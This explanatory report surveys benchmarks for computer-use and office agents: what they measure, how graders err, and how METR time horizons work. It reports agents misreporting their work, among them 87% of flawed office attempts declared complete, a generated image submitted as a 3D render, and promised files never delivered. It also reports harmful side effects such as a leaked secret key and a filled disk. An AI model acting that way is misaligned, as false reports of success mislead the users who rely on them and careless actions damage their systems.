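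In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account and matching them to charges on a bank's website. The form also requires employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email changes the claim. The records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about it before submitting the claim.

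To make such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab built 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records for an invented user. When a task requires the agent to ask the user a question, a language model plays that user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. The team wrote about 90% of the tasks, based on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible and that the grading made sense.

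Grading uses an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A checkpoint might test whether the claim has the right account code or includes a required receipt. Programs award most of the points by inspecting the final state. Language models award 11.5% of the total points, for criteria such as whether an email suits its purpose.

XLANG Lab tested seven models with up to 500 steps per task. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at its maximum reasoning effort, completing 20.6% of tasks at a cost of about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $26 per task. With 108 tasks, these rates have standard errors of roughly 3 to 4 points, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7, which completed 18.2%, could easily be due to chance.

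Success rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check the result. They had the most trouble with information missing from the instructions, such as the employee details in the expense claim. They also devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from mistakes.

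Some agents did damage while working on their tasks. One agent published a project's code with a secret access key still in it. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio onto a computer with 398 MB free and filled the disk. XLANG Lab reports such side effects separately from the main score.

### Full completion and partial credit

By the end of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 62.6% and Sai, an agent from Simular, had scored 73.0%. These are partial scores, the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. They do not show that agents have tripled their success rate since June, because the earlier 20.6% is a full-completion rate, the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 96% and a full-completion rate of zero.

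Steel lists both measures where available. Snorkel AI and Simular, which ran some of the tests in the table, helped create the benchmark.

| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not published | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
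| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Sai's 73.0% should therefore be compared with 54.8%, and its 28.3% with 20.6%. Full completion rose by about 8 points over the summer, not by the 52 points between 20.6% and 73.0%. On 1 September, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) listed the highest figure, 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run, which may explain part of the gain.

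The two measures can also rank agents differently. Sai has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but finishes slightly fewer tasks. In XLANG Lab's own tests, GPT-5.5 roughly tied with Opus 4.7 on partial score but trailed it by 5 points on full completion. Steel ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better, while Epoch AI charts full completion.

Full completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a whole task, because an expense claim with one wrong code may be rejected. Partial credit is more useful for following progress, because the full-completion score doesn't rise until an agent fixes the last error in a task. But partial credit is easy to misread: Cross took the 73% to mean that Sai could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help, when it finished just over a quarter.

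Scores that use the same measure may still come from different tests. XLANG Lab released a revised version of the benchmark in August, with changes to tasks and grading, and OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% on only the part of that version that runs offline. This makes Astra's near tie with Sai hard to interpret.

Grading intermediate steps doesn't always raise an agent's score. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. One possible reason is that the original checks only the end result, which an agent can reach without completing every subgoal.

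### WebRetriever and unfamiliar websites

Agents also do much worse on some tests of the live web than they do on WebVoyager. WebRetriever, from July 2026, has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. Dong, Fu and colleagues chose popular sites from eight sectors, including healthcare and manufacturing, and added specialised ones such as sources of business data. Agents start on a given site and may not use a search engine.

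The benchmark has three parts. In the first, the agent must reach the right page with the right filters set. In the second, it also receives a manual for the site. In the third, which has 100 tasks, it must find a fact and return it exactly. The table shows the results according to human graders.

| Agent | Reach the page | With a manual | Return the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
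| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |
| Average of all six agents | 21.1% | 29.2% | 11.8% |

These scores are low partly because the models were old by the time the results came out. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) cites later scores on the third part of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 is larger as well as newer than Sonnet 4.5, but the rise from 16% to 47% shows how quickly results on older models can become outdated.

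Age can't explain everything, because the same Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The variety of sites probably matters too, since a developer can adapt an agent to WebVoyager's 15 sites but hardly to 800. Dong, Fu and colleagues measured part of this effect by giving agents a manual for tasks the agents had first tried without one. Success rates rose by about 8 points, so unfamiliar menus and filters are an obstacle, but most of the failures remained even with the manual.

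The rule for success also has a large effect on scores. In the third part of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page in 43% of tasks but returned the right fact in only 21%. Giving credit for reaching the page would have about doubled its score. WebVoyager is more lenient in another way, since a search engine can directly find the answers to many of its tasks.

As on ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold made a large difference. Han entered a competition based on the third part of WebRetriever and used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Changes to the scaffold raised the score from 31 to 57 out of 100 hidden tasks, though some of this gain may be due to chance differences between runs.

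Han's largest single fix corrected where clicks landed. The service that ran the model shrank each screenshot to three-quarters of its width and height before the model saw it. The model gave accurate positions for the smaller image, but the scaffold applied them to the full-sized page, so every click landed too far up and to the left. To someone reading those runs, the agent would have seemed unable to find a button. A version that fixed this and some smaller faults completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8.

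Other faults were just as hard to see. The browser draws some drop-down menus outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshots. In one task, the agent clicked one of these menus nine times before giving up.

### How often graders are wrong

All these scores depend on the grader. Human judgment is the usual standard, but people disagree. In one study of web agents, two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of runs. Ordinary users agree less when choosing between two agents. When Anupam and colleagues showed new raters pairs of runs that other people had already compared, the majority's choice matched the original one in 63.2% of cases. Most of the disagreements involved ties.

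*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Online-Mind2Web benchmark and used human graders to evaluate six agents on it. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled disagreements. At the time, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. On the new benchmark, OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%. One was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which completed 30.7%, and the other three were newer.

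To find out why agents scored so high on WebVoyager, Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that made one Google search and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. About half of the WebVoyager tasks therefore required little or no skill at navigating a website.

The automatic judge was also at fault. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final reply, and it often believed false statements there. With GPT-4o as the model behind it, it agreed with people on 73.9% of runs. Xue and colleagues built a more careful judge called WebJudge, which works in three stages:

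1. It lists what a successful run must include, such as a certain location and price range.
2. It picks out the screenshots that bear on those requirements.
3. It decides from these screenshots and the list of actions, without the agent's final reply.

WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini, a reasoning model. The choice of model also affected how strictly WebJudge graded the runs.

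| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Human and automated scores still differ for later agents. Yutori's Navigator scored 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge, according to Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*. Browser Use's 97% comes from the company's own judge, so it isn't directly comparable with Operator's 61.3% from human graders. The rise from 30% to 97% in about a year is too large for grading alone to explain, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

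Programs that grade runs by fixed rules tend to reject successful ones. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic verdicts with expert labels on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. Of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules passed, 83.8% had really succeeded (precision), but the rules passed only 55.9% of all successful runs (recall). None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each judge passed were failures.

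The table shows the effect on success rates for WebArena.

| Model | Experts | Fixed rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

These errors affect some models more than others. The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic methods scored Qwen higher, so a developer relying on either method would have picked the weaker model.

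The rules often reject correct answers because of their wording. One agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence and failed because the program accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". The language-model judges too readily accept failed attempts as successes. When an agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the shopping cart, the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

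*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the benchmark's scoring program rejected its solution. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent was asked for the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

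| Benchmark | Recorded failures checked | Wrong verdicts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 17.5% | Valid solutions rejected |
| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% | Valid answers rejected |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 21.7% | CAPTCHAs and dead search pages |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 23 | 13.0% | Valid solutions rejected |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0% | – |

The 15.3% figure roughly agrees with the results of Lù and colleagues, although the error rate they found is much higher. Their rate is a share of the runs that really succeeded, while 15.3% is a share of the runs recorded as failures. If 30 of 100 runs really succeed, a recall of 55.9% means that the rules pass about 17 of them and reject 13. A precision of 83.8% means that the rules also pass about 3 runs that failed, which leaves 80 recorded failures. Thirteen of those 80, or about 16%, are really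 successes.

Because of these grading errors, a lead of a few points among high-scoring agents may reflect the grader as much as the agent. The best listed agent on WebArena scores 74.3%. If 21.7% of its recorded failures are really successes, its true rate would be about 80%, slightly above the human baseline. But Dong, Ma and colleagues checked only failures, and Lù and colleagues found that 21% of the runs WebArena's rules passed were really failures. Correcting for both errors would put the agent at about 64%. These error rates come from older and weaker agents, and the human baseline has its own grading errors, so neither correction is reliable.

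## Measuring document production and other office work

When an agent changes a setting or books a ticket, a program can usually check the result, because few outcomes count as correct. But a report or slide deck can be good in many ways, and a memo can have every fact right and be too badly organised to send to a client. Results on tests of office work therefore depend heavily on how researchers grade the documents, and in 2026 the best scores ranged from 3% to 98%.

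### Three ways to grade a document

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert comparison | A professional compares the agent's document with a person's, without knowing which is which | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |
| Rubric | A person or a language model checks the document against a list of requirements | A document can meet every requirement and still be unusable |
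| Program | A program compares the saved file with the expected result | Someone must be able to specify the right result in advance |

Rubrics work best when the requirements are factual. *APEX-Agents* (2026) uses them to grade tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, such as deciding whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. A language model can check such an answer fairly reliably. Rubrics are less suited to design work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried them on freelance projects and found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

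A program is the cheapest of the three and gives the same result every time. It can check whether a spreadsheet cell contains 200, but not whether a chart is persuasive.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. It favours occupations whose workers earn the most in total and work mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote from a client's request and a price list. It must look up the international health standards that the quote has to follow.

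OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts from the same occupations grade the work. The experts saw the brief and ranked two or more unlabelled documents, one of them by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes recognize a model by its style, and Grok's documents occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with 47.6% of its documents rated as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly better than that, losing only 26% of its comparisons.

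Individual verdicts are less certain, because two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of cases. They most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar", but they rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

Many of GPT-5's losses came from poor formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

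A high win rate doesn't translate directly into saved time, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The expected time for an expert using the model is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the expert slower.

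GDPval scores may also rise for reasons unrelated to skill. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 whole projects, most of them jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues bought past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. On average, the projects took the professionals 29 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice recording.

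Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned product. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is acceptable and at least as good as the professional's.

In the first round, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The agents succeeded on some projects, mostly sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

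Scores have risen quickly since then. The July 2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest come from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

| Agent or model | Results from | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
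| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 21.3% |

The gap between the top two equals one project. Part of the overall rise comes from better scaffolds. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a one-hour limit and little suitable software. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

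Evaluators in the first round agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

Language models can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted its strictness to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model and a convincing picture that was supposed to show it but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and language models are bad at operating such software. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

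### Why the two gave such different pictures

In February 2026, the highest score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's and count ties as successes, so the scoring rule explains little of the gap. The gap also isn't due to the top scores coming from different models, since Opus 4.6, which scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index, probably did at least as well on GDPval as the model that scored 74%.

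The main difference is the kind of work: GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and the results are usually text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of tasks such as making 3D models, animations and music, because its evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. That requirement excluded back-end programming, which language models are good at. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The index therefore probably understates how much remote work agents can do, while GDPval overstates it by leaving out work that needs specialised software.

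The difference in task length, 29 hours against 7, seems less important. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and got worse as tasks got longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates in July 2026 did not fall with project length. Agents still failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

The early scaffolds also lowered the agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. But they can explain only part of the gap, because the top score is still only 21% with much better scaffolds.

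### Simulated offices

Office work also involves finding things out from colleagues, which neither benchmark tests. To test this, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company where agents can browse internal websites, write code and message other employees, who are played by language models. The company has its own services for chat, shared files, code and project management, and a program awards partial credit at several checkpoints in each task (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025). In the revised version of *TheAgentCompany*, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks, including many of the simpler ones but few of the long ones.

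The 30% figure is too old to describe current agents. A newer test, ORGWorld, places agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the increase from 30% to 69.6% doesn't measure progress.

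### Office software from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, published a narrower test in December 2026 that covers only how well agents operate office software. Each of its 52 tasks gives the agent a short brief and some files to edit in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. The agent sees only screenshots and acts through clicks and keystrokes. Even with access to the page's code, it couldn't easily read a spreadsheet, because Office for the web draws much of its interface as an image.

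The company illustrates the method with a simple spreadsheet of office supplies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item | May | June |
| 2 | Paper | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | Ink | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | Tape | 16 | 18 |
| 5 | Total | 184 | |

The agent's task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 and save the file. The agent takes a screenshot, clicks on C5, types 200 and presses Enter. After saving the file, the agent calls a tool that ends the task. A program then opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. Checking the other cells would catch an agent that accidentally overwrote the May total. The program accepts either a typed number or a formula, although a formula would be more useful to anyone who later corrects the price of ink.

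The real tasks are longer, and most allow 120 steps. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, with partial credit for each item. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder in several ways, but found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

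Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models the company examined. Clicking and typing are no longer the problem, and Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to such errors. Trying again often doesn't help, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

Another of the company's tests has 80 tasks involving quantitative questions about spreadsheets and documents, each run five times. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly all five times on 62.5% of tasks, while the best single-attempt rate, by a different model, was 71.3% (Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*). A model with a 71.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task would get all five right on only about 18% of tasks. Here too, the models evidently fail consistently on some tasks and succeed consistently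 on others.

### The cost of using the browser

Artificial Analysis gave models the same files and briefs with tools for running code instead of a browser, to find out how much the browser adds to the cost. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with the code tools and cost much less to run.

| Model | Browser, per attempt | Code, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
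| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

The choice of model matters more than the choice of tools here. Terra in the browser costs less than a fifth as much as Opus with code, and the two models score the same in the browser.

Using code instead of the browser saves more on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis also wrote 25 banking tasks, with a median of 10 source files per task and limits of 350 to 900 steps. On these, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model.

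### Work reported as done

The prompt in the office test tells the agent to finish once it believes the work is complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A report of success is therefore weak evidence that a document has no mistakes. Because the 400 attempts exclude those with full marks, 87% is not the share of all success reports that are false. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, most reports of success will be true. But when something is wrong, the user will usually have to find it without help from the agent.

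Errors caused by misreading the screen are hard to fix. An agent that reads 52 as 62 will enter the wrong total, and the total will look right when the agent checks it. The error is also hard for a person to spot because the finished spreadsheet looks normal.

Agents have had similar problems on other tests. On GDPval, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often promised files that they didn't deliver. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on freelance projects tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic. That improved the results, so a model can find some of the mistakes when its only job is to look for them.

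### AA-Briefcase: projects with thousands of files

The banking tasks are based on one of the four projects in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis introduced in June (*Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). Each project lasts several simulated weeks, and together they contain 91 tasks, such as building a financial model or a board presentation. The agent must find what it needs among emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and company documents, some of which contradict each other. The benchmark includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages.

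A rubric checks whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. Separate comparisons with another model's work assess the quality of the agent's analysis and presentation. Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric score in June, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the requirements.

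When the better models failed, they had usually missed a requirement, while weaker ones often overlooked files or produced nothing usable. Tasks were harder when they required combining several sources. The best group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the brief, but about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (1796) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1781). Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1653. These ratings combine the rubric with the comparisons between models. They show that newer models do better work than older ones, but not how many tasks a model completes without a mistake, so they can't be compared with the 3% from June.

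The contrast with the 98% on the shorter office tasks is still informative. An agent that can enter a number correctly in any cell may be unable to work out which number belongs there, and AA-Briefcase tests choosing the number much more than entering it.

### What the tests leave out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent all the information it needs and little else, but real requests are often vaguer. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of vagueness by cutting GDPval briefs to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. AA-Briefcase and APEX-Agents are closer to office work because they hide the relevant facts among irrelevant files. However, the files always contain those facts, while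 in a real company some of what matters is known only to a colleague or has never been written down. Epoch AI's test on its own work, in which the leading models scored 65%, comes closer to these conditions.

The scores also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. On GDPval, a sales quote with an ugly layout and one that promises an illegal product both count as losses. The calculation of time saved also treats them the same, although the second mistake could cost a company far more than the saved hours are worth.

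Most of these tests also end with the first submission. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. In AA-Briefcase, the agent starts each task from scratch and never has to revise its own earlier work. OSWorld 2.0 and TheAgentCompany include simulated people the agent can ask for information, but they don't review drafts and ask for changes.

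The lack of revision may make agents look better or worse than they are. Some clients change their minds after seeing a draft, and an agent might handle that badly. But an agent that draws one wall of a floor plan in the wrong place fails the project, whereas a real client would probably point out the mistake and accept the corrected plan.

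## Measuring progress by how long a task takes a person

Percentages from tests like OSWorld and AA-Briefcase don't show how much harder one test is than another, because each applies only to its own set of tasks. METR, the organisation that tested simple GPT-4 agents in 2023, proposed a common scale based on how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale to put GPT-2 and the reasoning model o3 on the same chart.

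### How the method works

METR measures an agent's time horizon in five steps:

1. It assembles tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170: 66 that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours. A program scores each task.
2. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
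3. An agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in 2026. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the run must reach a threshold that represents human performance.
4. A statistical program fits a curve to the agent's results, which gives its chance of success for any human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the time at which it passes through 80%.

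The average in step 2 is a geometric mean. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, its human time is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes. A fourth person who gives up after three hours doesn't affect the result.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The program estimates h, the agent's 50% horizon, and β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, an increase from one minute to two counts as much as an increase from four hours to eight.

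Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 (both numbers are invented). The formula then simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + t/h). The table applies it to five of the tasks Kwa and colleagues describe.

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | nearly 100% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 99% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 93% |
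| Write a program that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 68% |
| Make a program for testing share trades 30 times faster | 8 hours | 20% |

The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so this agent has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a β of 0.8, success would fall more slowly with length and the 80% horizon would be 21 minutes. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

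METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on thousands of random resamples of its data. Each resample draws first from the families of related tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the runs of each task. The intervals are wide, but the errors are similar for all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident about the rate of growth than about any single model's horizon.

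### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by the time a person needs to do it. People often misread it as the time an agent can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Time an agent spends on a task it fails does not lengthen its horizon.

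METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. Copying figures from 200 invoices might take a person a whole day, but it doesn't count as long because it is one short task repeated 200 times. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

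A model with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The office tests in the previous section showed a similar pattern.

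The people METR times are skilled but new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task rated at two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents succeeded on these issues as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the horizon is measured by how long employees take on their own tasks, it is therefore likely to be much shorter than the published one.

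According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people share the chart widely online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Besides the difference between newcomers and experienced staff, it notes that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are "cleaner" than most paid work. The tasks have complete instructions, need no contact with other people and end in a result that a program can score.

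### From two seconds to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
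| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 h | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

GPT-3 also had a horizon of only seconds. METR had to write the 66 shortest tasks to measure such early models, and a person can do most of these tasks in the time it takes to read them.

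Several of these models have more than one published horizon. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. The January suite raised that horizon by 11%, raised GPT-5's by 55% and lowered the first GPT-4's by 35%. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an unintended penalty term in the regression it uses for curve fitting, so the January figures in the table are slightly out of date. These revisions are small compared with the growth from seconds to hours, but large enough to reverse the order of two models released in the same season.

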